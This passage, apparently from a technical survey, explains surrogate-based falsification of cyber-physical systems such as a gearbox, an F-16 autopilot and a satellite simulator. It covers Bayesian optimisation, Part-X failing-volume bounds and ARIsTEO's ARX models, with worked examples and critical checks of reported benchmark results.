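Suppose n runs have produced the robustness values y. Let K be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between all pairs of simulated inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between an untried input x and each simulated one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, give the prediction and its variance as

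μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

where I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the variance of any noise in the robustness values, which is zero if repeating a run always gives the same result. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance starts at s² and shrinks near simulated inputs.

Suppose s = 10 and the only data point is a noise-free run with robustness 8. One length-scale away from that run, the kernel has fallen to 61% of its maximum, so the prediction is 4.9 with a standard deviation of 8.0. Three length-scales away, the run has almost no influence, and the prediction is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 10. The prediction falls towards zero because these formulas assume an average robustness of zero before any data. Zero is also the boundary between passing and failing, so the model gives unexplored regions a failure probability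 of about one half unless the tester first recentres the data. This is far too high for a mature system, but it does send the search into those regions.

### Choosing the next simulation

Acquisition functions differ in how they weigh a low prediction against a large uncertainty. In the formulas below, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

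- The probability of violation is the chance that the robustness at x is below zero, Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)).
- The lower confidence bound is μ(x) − βσ(x). The search simulates the input where it is lowest, and a larger β means more exploration.
- Expected improvement is the average amount by which x would beat y\*, the lowest robustness found so far, counting a result that is no better as zero. With z = (y\* − μ(x))/σ(x), it equals (y\* − μ(x))Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z).
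- Thompson sampling draws one random function from the Gaussian process and simulates the input where that function is lowest.

Suppose candidate A has a predicted robustness of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, candidate B has a predicted robustness of 6 with a standard deviation of 5, and the lowest robustness observed so far is 5.

| Rule | A | B | Next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest prediction | 4 | 6 | A |
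| Probability of violation | 0.00003 | 0.12 | B |
| Lower confidence bound with β = 1 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Expected improvement | 1.08 | 1.53 | B |
| Probability of beating the lowest value so far | 0.84 | 0.42 | A |

B has the higher predicted robustness, but it is far more likely to be a failure, because its true robustness would have to be only 1.2 standard deviations below the prediction, compared with four for A.

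The last row shows the probability of improvement rule in its usual form. It selects A, which will probably lower the robustness a little but will almost certainly not produce a failure. Ramezani and colleagues therefore replace the lowest robustness found so far with a fixed target of 0 or −1. With a target of 0, the rule becomes the probability of violation. For the lower confidence bound, they increase β slowly with the number of simulations j, as √(0.125 log(2j + 1)). This gives about 0.7 after 20 simulations and just under 1 after 1,000, both above 0.5, the value beyond which the lower confidence bound selects B.

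### Early results from 2017

In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) spread candidate inputs evenly over the space at each step and pick one at random, with chances proportional to the probability of violation. The search also chooses the times of the control points. It starts with constant signals and gradually adds control points, each with a time and a value to search over. In one of their examples, a failure requires the input to change between 0.51 and 0.55 seconds. Evenly spaced control points can achieve this only if there are at least nine of them, but a single movable point can be placed within that interval.

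They tested the method on the gearbox with 50 searches per requirement. The baseline was whichever search in the S-TaLiRo toolbox did best on each requirement, and the options included uniform random sampling. One requirement is that if the engine stays at or below 4,000 rpm, the car does not exceed 75 km/h in the first ten seconds. Their method needed 8.5 simulations on average to violate it, compared with 13.6 for an earlier Gaussian-process method and 43.1 for the best S-TaLiRo search. On another requirement, the best S-TaLiRo search was random sampling, which needed 11 simulations, compared with 7.7 for their method.

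The new method needed fewer simulations but more computing time. Random sampling took 1.25 seconds for 11 simulations, while the new method took 7.1 seconds for 7.7. These figures imply that each simulation took about 0.11 seconds and that the Gaussian process added about 0.8 seconds to each. The method would therefore save time on this requirement only if a simulation took more than about 1.9 seconds. On the requirement where it saved the most simulations, the break-even point is about 0.24 seconds. Silvetti and colleagues used an unoptimised prototype, and many industrial simulators take much longer than either break-even time.

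Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and co-authors published the other early study in the same year. According to Ramezani and colleagues, Deshmukh's team found Bayesian optimisation comparable to CMA-ES. The team handled long input vectors by random embedding, which searches over a short vector of, say, five numbers and multiplies it by a random matrix to get the full input of forty. This works if only a few directions in the large space affect robustness, because a random five-dimensional slice will then probably reach the important values.

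Ramezani and colleagues see two weaknesses in this remedy. Many short vectors map to points outside the allowed ranges, and moving those points to the nearest limit makes the search return to the boundary repeatedly. The tester also has to choose the length of the short vector. Deshmukh and co-authors used different embeddings for different examples and gave no clear rule for choosing one.

### Local models and prior knowledge

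Without an embedding, ordinary Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many control points. A few hundred runs leave most of a forty-dimensional box unexplored. Uncertainty is greatest at the edges, where the model extrapolates, so the acquisition function keeps selecting inputs there. Ramezani and colleagues tested two remedies.

The first is TuRBO, an existing method that fits the Gaussian process only inside a smaller box, called a trust region, centred on the best input so far. The box doubles in size after a series of improvements and halves when the search stops making progress. Once it shrinks below a set minimum, the search discards it and starts a new one. TuRBO normally uses Thompson sampling, but Ramezani and colleagues adapted it to also use the lower confidence bound and their version of probability of improvement.

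Their other remedy, πBO, adds the tester's guess about where failures lie. It multiplies the acquisition function by π(x)^(β\*/j), where π is the guess written as a probability distribution, β\* is the tester's confidence in it and j is the iteration number. The exponent shrinks towards zero as j grows, so a wrong guess loses its influence. They used a U-shaped guess that gives the outer parts of each input's range four times the weight of the inner parts, because many benchmark failures occur at extreme inputs.

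The guess's influence may fade too slowly when there are many inputs. If the weights multiply across inputs and β\* is 10, the search at iteration 100 still favours a corner over the centre by a factor of 4 with ten inputs and 256 with forty.

### Success rates with 1,000 simulations

Ramezani and colleagues ran 20 searches for each method and requirement, and every search had a budget of 1,000 simulations. They used two baselines without a learned model. Line search draws random lines through the input space and optimises along them. The other alternates between uniform random draws and corners, which are inputs with every number at its minimum or maximum.

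The table shows eight of the eleven requirements they class as hard. Each cell gives the percentage of searches that found a violation, followed by the average number of simulations per successful search. The TuRBO column is for the lower confidence bound.

| Requirement | Inputs | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | TuRBO | πBO | Line search | Corners and random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
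| Gearbox: speed below 65 for 20 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 40 | 0 | 100 (225) | 0 | 100 (75) | 0 |
| Gearbox: speed at most 85 for 10 s unless the engine reaches 4,500 rpm | 10 | 0 | 100 (161) | 90 (293) | 30 (543) | 0 |
| Gearbox: one particular sequence of gears never occurs | 10 | 0 | 25 (507) | 35 (525) | 25 (568) | 30 (621) |
| Five cars in a column: the last two regularly keep a gap | 8 | 0 | 80 (348) | 30 (629) | 40 (381) | 0 |
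| The same, with more control points | 40 | 0 | 95 (717) | 0 | 10 (620) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet: position settles near its target | 3 | 35 (230) | 15 (570) | 25 (299) | 45 (400) | 0 |
| Signal-converter circuit: internal states stay within bounds | 4 | 100 (108) | 90 (124) | 100 (149) | 100 (249) | 0 |
| F-16: the aircraft never hits the ground | 3 | 25 (685) | 70 (303) | 60 (350) | 65 (530) | 5 (767) |

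Across all eleven hard requirements, TuRBO succeeded in 80% of searches, line search in 65%, πBO in about 40%, ordinary Bayesian optimisation in 16%, and corners with random draws in 9%. TuRBO's gain over line search was largest for the column of cars with 40 inputs. If each unsuccessful search counts as its full 1,000 simulations, TuRBO used about 770 simulations per failure found, and line search about 9,600.

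The study did not run uniform random search on its own, but its results limit how well random search could have done. On eight of the hard requirements, the baseline of corners and random draws never found a failure. At least half of its simulations were uniform draws, so about 10,000 uniform draws per requirement found no failure. If as many as 0.03% of uniform draws caused a failure, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 10,000. Even at that rate, a search of 1,000 random draws would find a failure only 26% of the time. TuRBO succeeded in at least 80% of searches on seven of these eight requirements, so it clearly beat random search there.

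But "hard" here means hard for the baseline of corners and random draws. On another thirteen requirements, that baseline succeeded every time, with averages between 1 and 178 simulations, while TuRBO succeeded in 79% of searches. For one gearbox requirement, the baseline needed 5 simulations on average, and TuRBO found a failure in 30% of searches. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 97% of searches on these thirteen requirements because it tends to explore the edges, and so found the failures in the corners.

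TuRBO and line search both had an average success rate of 79% over all 24 requirements. The learned model therefore gave no overall advantage over a good search without one, although it did better on the hardest cases. A tester could get much of the benefit of both by using the first 100 to 200 simulations for corners and random draws, then switching to TuRBO if they all pass.

The number of control points mattered as much as the choice of method. With eight inputs, every method found a violation of the gearbox's speed limit of 120 in every search, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed only 7 simulations on average. With 40 inputs, no method found a violation in any search. Full throttle without braking is one of 256 corners of the eight-input space, but one of about a trillion corners of the 40-input space.

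### Jumps and plateaus

A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel also works poorly when robustness values jump or stay constant. On the gear-sequence requirement in the table, robustness takes only two values, so the model has no information about where failures are until the search finds one. The best version of TuRBO succeeded in 45% of searches and the baseline of corners and random draws in 30%. With only 20 searches each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

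Local models help when robustness is smooth within regions and jumps between them, because a small box may contain no jump. Part-X, a method for estimating how much of the input space fails, uses local Gaussian processes for the same reason. But a local model can lead the search away from failures if the nearby slope is misleading. Ramezani and colleagues included an artificial two-input problem in which robustness falls in the direction away from the failing corner. On its hardest setting, TuRBO with the lower confidence bound succeeded in 55% of searches, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded in all of them and took 52 simulations on average.

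Silvetti and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling the parts of a requirement separately. For "A and B", they fit one Gaussian process to the robustness of A and another to that of B. They then estimate the probability of violation as one minus the product of the two probabilities of satisfaction. In an artificial example, the robustness of one part was a smooth curve and that of the other was flat with two narrow dips. Finding a failure took 55 evaluations on average with a single model of the combined robustness, and 17 with two separate models. Multiplying the probabilities treats A and B as independent, which is an approximation because both depend on the same run.

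### The cost of fitting, and cheaper simulators

Fitting a Gaussian process to n runs requires inverting the n-by-n matrix K, and the computation grows with the cube of n. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 makes each fit take about a thousand times as much computation, and the loop refits after every simulation. This slows the method most when failures are rare and the search is long. Local models need less computation because each uses only the runs in its own region. Ramezani and colleagues do not report computing times, so it is unclear how slow a simulator must be before TuRBO saves time as well as simulations.

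When the simulator itself is the main expense, a tester can do part of the search on a simpler one. This is called multi-fidelity optimisation. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization* (2019) describes an early version for falsification. Shahrooei and colleagues link the two simulators by assuming that

ρ_high(x) = η ρ_low(x) + gap(x),

where ρ_high and ρ_low are the robustness in the detailed and the simple simulator, η is a constant estimated from data, and the gap has its own Gaussian process. A cheap run then also improves the prediction for the expensive simulator, and does so more when the two agree closely. At each step, the method estimates how much each possible run would reveal about the location of the lowest robustness, divides that by the cost of the run, and picks the input and simulator with the highest ratio.

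They tested this on three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. The method used 10% to 24% fewer runs on the detailed simulator than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They assumed that a detailed run takes five times as much computation as a simple one, so if simple runs replaced detailed ones one for one, total computation fell by 8% to 19%.

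This is weak evidence for a saving in practice. The simple simulators were copies of the detailed ones with added noise or rounded values, so they closely resembled the originals, and they were only assumed to need less computation. Failures were also common. On the cart-pole problem, 20 evaluations were enough to find 20 failures, and the lowest robustness found averaged −0.102 for the new method and −0.098 for random search. On the landing problem, ordinary Bayesian optimisation averaged −0.55, which was lower than the new method's −0.36 with the noisy simulator and −0.49 with the rounded one.

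### Several requirements at once

A tester usually has several requirements and can compute the robustness of all of them from a single simulation. The simplest approach is to join them with "and" and minimise the combined robustness, but this value reflects only the requirement with the smallest margin, as in Ernst and Fejlek's gearbox experiment.

Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos proposed minBO in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (2021). The method fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness of each requirement. For each requirement, it finds the input with the highest expected improvement over the lowest robustness that any requirement has reached. It then simulates the best of these inputs and updates all the models with the result. The computation for fitting and searching the models grows in proportion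 to the number of requirements, but each step needs only one simulation.

On an artificial two-dimensional problem with three components, minBO came within 0.4 of the true minimum on average after 50 evaluations, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation was 6.3 away. Mathesen and colleagues also report that minBO did better on the gearbox and on an F-16 autopilot. They compared minBO only with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which did little better than corners and random draws on Ramezani and colleagues' hard problems.

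Separate models do not completely remove the problem of different scales, because expected improvement is measured in the units of the requirement. Suppose the lowest robustness so far is 2. An engine-speed model that predicts 500 with a standard deviation of 400 gives an expected improvement of about 20, while a car-speed model that predicts 3 with a standard deviation of 2 gives about 0.4. Yet the probabilities of violation are similar, at 11% and 7%. Unless the tester rescales the signals, the engine requirement will receive most of the simulations.

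ConBO-LS (Conjunctive Bayesian Optimization – Large Scale) competes in ARCH-COMP. Khandait and colleagues describe it as using the dependencies between requirements, so that a run's result for one also informs the search on another. Working on every requirement in a long list at each step would take a lot of computation, so a sampler selects a subset that looks promising. When a run violates a requirement, ConBO-LS removes it from the list and continues with the rest. If there is only one requirement, ConBO-LS reduces to ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

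In the competition, ConBO-LS starts with 100 sampled inputs and shares one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. The ten gearbox requirements therefore get 150 simulations each, although the rules allow 1,500 each, so the scores understate what ConBO-LS could do with the full budget. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2022) uses neural networks trained during the search, instead of Gaussian processes, to generate tests for combined requirements.

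### Two failure zones in a driving function

Finding one failure may be enough to reject a system, but developers who want to repair it need to know about every kind of failure. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds in a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a two-lane road. The planner repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose the car's steering and speed. In some scenarios the car leaves the road, and in others the solver finds no valid solution at the start, so the car never moves.

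The researchers first located the failures by simulating a full grid of 1,331 scenarios that varied the speeds of both vehicles and the distance between them. A clustering algorithm separated the results into 56 runs that left the road, 52 solver failures and 1,223 successes. They then ran Bayesian optimisation, starting with 15 runs, and stopped each search when it had found both kinds of failure or reached 150 simulations.

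The Gaussian process predicted either how far the car moved sideways or whether the solver had worked. Each measure was tested with two acquisition functions, Thompson sampling and probability of improvement, with ten searches for each combination. Thompson sampling found both failure zones in every search. With sideways movement, probability of improvement missed one zone in five of the ten searches because it kept choosing points near the first failure it had found. With the solver's status, it missed one in two of the ten.

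Sideways movement does not reveal the solver failures. When the solver fails, the car stays at its starting position of 1.75 metres, well below the 3.5 metres that count as leaving the road, so the model predicts that this zone is safe. The solver's status does identify the zone, but it is the same for every other run, so it cannot guide the search until the search happens to reach a failure.

The researchers combined the two measures in a larger test that added the car's position in its lane, wind and road friction. A search using only sideways movement quickly found cases in which the car left the road, but one run took 472 simulations to find a solver failure. A search that alternated between the two measures at each step found solver failures sooner and more consistently.

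Awasthi and colleagues conclude that their method needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the full grids, which had 1,331 and 19,800 scenarios. But a random search can also stop once it has found both kinds of failure. Judging by the sizes of the failure zones in the grids, uniform random search would need about 37 simulations on average with three inputs and 28 with six. With three inputs, the median number of simulations for Bayesian optimisation was below 100, which doesn't establish whether it beat random search. With six inputs, each search began with 30 runs chosen without the model, and 30 random simulations would find both kinds of failure about two-thirds of the time.

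The stopping rule also relied on knowing from the grid that there were exactly two zones. A tester without a grid would not know whether there was a third zone left to find.

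## Estimating how much of the input space fails: Part-X

A tester who has seen 1,500 simulations pass still needs to know how much of the input space could fail. Uniform random search can bound this share without a surrogate model. If N inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that all of them pass drops below 5% once the failing share exceeds about 3/N. So with 95% confidence, 1,500 passes in a row rule out a failing share above 0.2%, and 15,000 rule out one above 0.02%.

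This formula does not work for a guided search, which concentrates its simulations in some parts of the input space and so reveals little about the rest. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization* (Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a surrogate search that, when it finds no failure, also measures how certain a tester can be that none exists. Some of the same researchers later developed Part-X (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021), which is designed to estimate what share of the input space fails and to map where the failures are.

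### How Part-X divides the input space

Part-X fits many local Gaussian processes instead of one for the whole space. The numbers below are the settings Khandait and colleagues list for the 2026 competition.

1. Cut the input space in half along a randomly chosen input.
2. In each undecided part, make sure there are at least 20 simulations spread over the part, then add 20 more, each at the point with the highest expected improvement.
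3. Fit a Gaussian process to the robustness values in that part alone.
4. Pick 500 random points in the part. At each one, compute the predicted robustness minus and plus 1.96 standard deviations. Note the lowest of the lower limits and the highest of the upper limits, repeat this 20 times and average the results. This step needs no simulation.
5. Label the part "satisfying" if the lowest limit is above zero and "violating" if the highest limit is below zero. Otherwise it stays undecided.
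6. Divide 50 more simulations among the labelled parts, giving more to those with a higher predicted chance of failure. Withdraw a label if the new results contradict it.
7. Cut the undecided parts in half again and return to step 2, until the budget of 2,000 simulations runs out or the parts reach a minimum size.

Part-X runs most of its simulations near the boundary between passing and failing, because the parts of the input space there stay undecided longest. It keeps simulating after the first violation because it needs the remaining simulations to estimate how much of the space fails.

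One way to estimate that share is to add up the violating and undecided parts. This overestimates the share because an undecided part may be mostly safe. The better estimate uses the Gaussian processes to predict which points fail inside every part. Pedrielli and colleagues compared the two estimates on mathematical functions with two inputs, using 5,000 evaluations per run. For the Goldstein-Price function, the estimated area below zero was 0.302 from random sampling, 0.304 from the Gaussian processes and 1.176 from adding up the parts. For Himmelblau's function, whose negative area is in separate pieces, the three figures were 17.0, 17.7 and 32.0.

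### What the guarantee assumes

Pedrielli and colleagues prove a limit on how much volume Part-X mislabels. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The input space and the robustness values are bounded, and the system gives the same result whenever a run is repeated.
- The space divides into regions within which robustness is smooth. It may jump between them.
- The variance and length-scales of each Gaussian process are known. In practice, Part-X estimates them from the simulations.
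- The initial simulations in each part are enough for a model that passes cross-validation, meaning that it predicts held-out runs well.

The proof also treats errors in different parts as independent. For a part with n simulations it uses the quantity

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where α is a significance level and p is a probability taken from the Gaussian process. The mislabelled volume stays within the tester's chosen tolerance with a probability of at least the product of 1 − δ over all labelled parts.

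This guarantee is very weak at the competition's budget. With 40 simulations in a part, α = 0.05 and p = 1 (the most favourable value), δ is 0.28. For ten labelled parts, the guaranteed probability is 0.72^10, or less than 4%. It would rise to about 84% with 1,000 simulations in each part.

The 95% bounds that Pedrielli and colleagues report come from a simpler calculation. They ran Part-X 50 times on each problem, and the bounds match the average of the 50 estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. These bounds show how much the runs differ, so if every run has the same error, the interval will be narrow but miss the true value.

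### A case where it works well

Part-X did very well on a simulated F-16 autopilot that has to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The inputs were the starting roll, pitch and yaw angles. Pedrielli and colleagues repeated the test from several altitudes, with 5,000 simulations per Part-X run.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a failure (of 50) | Part-X estimate (failures per million inputs) | Random searches with a failure (of 50) | Random estimate (per million) |
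|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 687 | 50 | 679 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 4.9 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 4.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The random searches must have used far more than 5,000 simulations each. At 2,338 feet, 15 of them found a failure, but failures made up only 2.3 per million simulations, so each search must have run at least about 130,000. A random search of 5,000 simulations would have had about a 1% chance of finding a failure there, while Part-X found one in 70% of its runs.

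The Part-X estimates were also precise. At 2,300 feet, random sampling would need over 11 million draws per run to produce estimates that varied as little from run to run.

At a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet, Part-X estimated about three failures per million inputs. There were probably none, because the lowest robustness found rises by about one foot for each foot of starting altitude and reaches zero at roughly 2,338.44 feet. Overestimating failures is harmless in a safety argument, because it makes the system look slightly worse than it is.

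This was a favourable problem, with only three inputs and a robustness value, the lowest altitude reached, that seems to vary smoothly with them.

### The competition results

The competition is a harder test, with ten inputs for the gearbox and twenty for a column of five cars. Its 2026 report reprints Part-X results from 2022. *Inside the Box*, a master's thesis by Khandait (2022), contains the same figures along with the random-search results, and shows that Part-X and random search used the same control points.

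The table covers seven requirements with fixed-format inputs. Each method had ten runs, with up to 2,000 simulations per run for Part-X and 1,500 for random search. The averages cover successful runs only. The last column is the fraction of all random search draws that produced a failure.

| Requirement | Part-X: successful runs (average simulations) | Part-X: 95% bounds on failing share | Random search: successful runs (average simulations) | Failing share implied by random search |
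|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 10 (30.5) | 0 to 0.056% | 0 | below 0.02% |
| AT2: engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (6.5) | 11.6% to 27.7% | 10 (18.8) | 5.3% |
| AT52: car stays in second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (66.5) | 0 to 0 | 10 (74.1) | 1.3% |
| AT54: the same for fourth gear | 10 (85.0) | 0 to 7.7% | 10 (47.9) | 2.1% |
| AT6a: speed stays below 35 for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s | 10 (153.7) | 5.8% to 19.4% | 10 (156.6) | 0.6% |
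| CCx: all gaps between neighbouring cars stay above 7.5 | 10 (607.1) | 0 to 0 | 6 (396.7) | 0.07% |
| CC4: the gap between the last two cars regularly reaches 8 and stays there for 5 s | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 | below 0.02% |

Part-X saves by far the most simulations on AT1. It found a violation in every run after about 30 simulations, while random search found none in 15,000 draws. Dividing the input space contributed little to this, because after 30 simulations Part-X had cut the space only once and was about ten simulations into its first guided phase. It was still doing nearly ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which tends to sample corners of the input space early, and the violation is in a corner.

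Part-X needed about as many simulations as random search on most of the other requirements, and more on AT54. Khandait notes that Part-X has no rule for which part of the input space to explore first, which makes it slower to find a first failure than a search designed for that purpose.

Fitting the models also took extra time. In the thesis, simulation always took up more than 99.8% of the total time for random search, compared with 45.5% to 96.2% for Part-X with fixed-format inputs.

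### Checking the bounds against random search

For AT52, Part-X's upper bound on the failing share of the input space is zero, yet Part-X found a violation in all ten of its own runs. The ten random searches also succeeded, after 74.1 simulations on average. Together they found ten failures in 741 draws, or about 1.3%. Ten failures give only a rough estimate, but even the low end of its 95% interval, which runs from about 0.6% to 2.3%, is above Part-X's upper bound.

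Rounding does not explain the zero, because the same table gives an upper bound as small as 0.0027%. If the true share for AT52 were that small, finding ten failures would take about 370,000 random draws.

The bounds for CCx are wrong in the same way. Six random searches found a violation and four used all 1,500 simulations without finding one, so there were six failures in about 8,400 draws, or 0.07%. Part-X found violations in all ten runs, but its upper bound is again zero.

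For CC4, neither method found a violation in either input format. The 15,000 passing draws in each format are still consistent with a failing share of up to 0.02%. Another surrogate search in the thesis did find a violation in the free format, with the same control points. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, list it as confirmed by the competition's validator, which re-simulates submitted inputs. An upper bound of zero is therefore too low here too, though perhaps only slightly.

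Other bounds are too high. If at least 5.8% of inputs violated AT6a, random search would need about 17 simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 157. Part-X's own results also suggest the bound is too high, since it needed 154 simulations even though its early ones are spread over the space. Of the ten fixed-format intervals for the gearbox, three fit the random-search results, six are too high, and the one for AT52 is too low.

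### Why the bounds might be wrong

One likely reason is that 2,000 simulations are too few to divide a ten-dimensional space finely. If every part stays undecided, the budget allows about five rounds of halving, which produces 32 parts. Halving each of the ten inputs once would produce 1,024 parts. Each local model therefore covers a large region, and robustness may change abruptly within it.

Jumps are especially likely for AT52, because the gear signal takes only four values. The Gaussian process may then predict passes a short distance from a failing run. If it predicts failure only within a tenth of each input's range on either side of that run, the predicted failing region covers 0.2^10, or about one ten-millionth, of the space. If Part-X measures the failing volume with 10,000 random points per part, as in step 4, the points will almost always miss this region.

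The calculated bounds would then not show the error. If the competition figures also come from the spread between runs, ten estimates of zero give an interval from zero to zero, because they have no spread. The thesis comments that zero estimates become positive at a higher confidence level, so it does not treat a printed zero as proof that no failures exist.

The opposite error probably comes from counting uncertain points as failures. Ernst and colleagues define the failing volume as the set of points where a chosen quantile of the predicted robustness is below zero. If the quantile is low, a point can count as failing even when the model predicts that it passes. The margins in AT6a can run to thousands of rpm, so the model's uncertainty may be hundreds of rpm wide and put the quantile below zero at many safe points.

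A mistake in running the experiments or preparing the table is also possible. The thesis and the competition reports print identical results, but the thesis lists 10 guided simulations per part and the reports list 20. Khandait and colleagues say they refrain from analysing the bounds in depth.

For two requirements on an engine's fuel controller, AFC27 and AFC29, Part-X reported violations in all ten runs, but the validator confirmed none of them. The report attributes similar mismatches in two other tools to rounding. Throttle values just below the limit of 61.2 became exactly 61.2 in the exported files, which made the inputs invalid. The report does not say whether this also happened to Part-X. Part-X's bounds for AFC27 are doubtful in any case. They put the failing share of the input space at 59% to 73%. If that were correct, an evenly spread sample would usually contain a failure within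 the first two simulations, but Part-X needed 34 on average.

### What the bounds can support in a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Towards Assurance Case Evidence Generation through Search Based Testing*, Cao, Thibeault and colleagues (2021) point out that falsification adds little to such a case if it offers no guarantee when it finds no failure. In the journal version of the Part-X paper, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) suggest that testers can keep adding simulations until the estimates give them the confidence they want.

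The competition results do not support using the upper bound as a stopping rule. A tester who stopped when the bound reached zero would have accepted the gearbox even though about one input in 75 violated AT52.

The map of the input space is more useful. Violations confirmed in simulation are solid evidence of failure, and the violating and undecided parts show where to test next. To check the parts labelled satisfying, a tester can draw new inputs from them uniformly at random. If 3,000 draws all pass, at most 0.1% of those parts fails, with 95% confidence, even if the Gaussian processes are inaccurate. This check takes more simulations than the whole Part-X run, so the model reduces the work of finding failures much more than the work of showing that they are rare.

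A bound on the failing volume, even if correct, does not give the probability of failure in use, because drivers do not choose throttle and brake values uniformly at random. They often hold the throttle down without braking on a motorway slip road, for example, so a safety case would have to weight the inputs by how often they occur. Pedrielli and colleagues interpret the failing volume as the probability that a failing input exists. For AT1 that probability is 1, but failing inputs make up less than 0.02% of the space.

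## Approximating the system's dynamics: ARIsTEO and a satellite simulator

Part-X needs at least 40 simulations in a region before it can label that region. On a satellite simulator used by the company LuxSpace, each simulation covers 24 hours of flight and takes about 84 minutes, so 40 would take more than two days and the competition's budget of 1,500 would take nearly three months. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool designed for simulators like this. Its surrogate approximates the system's dynamics, so it predicts whole output signals, and it can start from a single simulation.

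The satellite simulator is a Simulink model with 2,192 blocks. Its inputs are the temperatures of four components that sense or control the satellite's orientation, and its output is that orientation. Each temperature signal has 16 control points, so a complete input is 64 numbers. The main requirement is that the satellite never points more than 2 degrees away from its target during the 24 simulated hours.

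### The loop

1. Simulate the real model once and record its input and output signals.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recorded signals.
3. Search the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement. ARIsTEO uses the S-TaLiRo toolbox for this, with a limit of 100 or 1,000 surrogate runs in the original experiments.
4. Simulate that input on the real model. If it violates the requirement there too, report it and stop.
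5. If the failure is spurious, add the new signals to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

The pattern comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a formal verification technique that checks a simplified model and refines it whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. The simplified model usually allows everything the real system can do, so if the model has no failures, the real system has none either. A fitted surrogate may miss some of the real system's behavior, so finding no failures in the surrogate doesn't show that the system has none.

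### One step of an ARX model

Step 2 relies on system identification, a set of methods for building a model of a dynamic system from recordings of its inputs and outputs. One of the simplest such models is ARX (autoregressive with exogenous input), which predicts the next output as a weighted sum of past outputs and inputs:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₙy(t−n) + b₁u(t−k) + … + bₘu(t−k−m+1) + e(t).

Here y is the output, u is the input and e(t) is the part of the output that the weighted sum doesn't account for. The tester chooses the number of past outputs n, the number of past inputs m and the delay k before an input takes effect. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimise the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded outputs.

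With n, m and k all equal to 2, the model has four weights. Suppose a fit to a car's throttle and speed gives a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = −0.52, b₁ = 0.02 and b₂ = 0.01. If the last two speeds were 60 and 58, and the throttle was at 80 two steps ago and 50 three steps ago, the predicted speed is

1.5 × 60 − 0.52 × 58 + 0.02 × 80 + 0.01 × 50 = 61.94.

The model then uses 61.94 as the latest speed to predict the next one, which is 64.11 if the throttle stays at 80. It repeats this until the end of the run, and each step takes only a few multiplications.

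Small errors in the weights can lead to large errors in later predictions, because each prediction feeds into the next. With the throttle held at 80, the speed in this example settles at 120. If the fitted a₂ were −0.51 instead of −0.52, the first prediction would change by only 0.58, but the speed would settle at 240.

### Why one simulation can be enough to start

After one satellite run, a Gaussian process that predicts robustness would have one data point in a 64-dimensional space. The same run gives ARIsTEO about 2.8 million samples of the signals, one for every 0.03 seconds of flight. An ARX model with four inputs and the settings above has ten weights to fit, two for past outputs and two for each input. It would still have ten if each temperature had 100 control points instead of 16.

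But the samples all come from one run, so they cover only the conditions that occurred in it. If the satellite stayed close to its target throughout, the data contain little about how it behaves far from the target.

The search in step 3 still follows robustness, so plateaus and mismatched scales can mislead it, but it can run many more steps because each one takes little compute.

### The original experiments

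Menghi and colleagues compared seven model structures, including ARX. Five were linear and two nonlinear. They tried five settings of each on five models that run quickly, with 100 repetitions. For the main experiments they chose a Box-Jenkins model, a linear structure that describes disturbances separately from the system's response to its inputs. A linear state-space model found violations in 52.4% of searches, compared with 46.4% for the Box-Jenkins model, but needed more iterations.

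The ARIsTEO study used quick models because the full set of experiments would have taken an estimated 50 years or so on the satellite simulator. Comparing the two tools by their computing times on those models, or by number of iterations, would have been unfair. The study therefore timed both tools on the satellite simulator and used the results to convert iterations into estimated hours.

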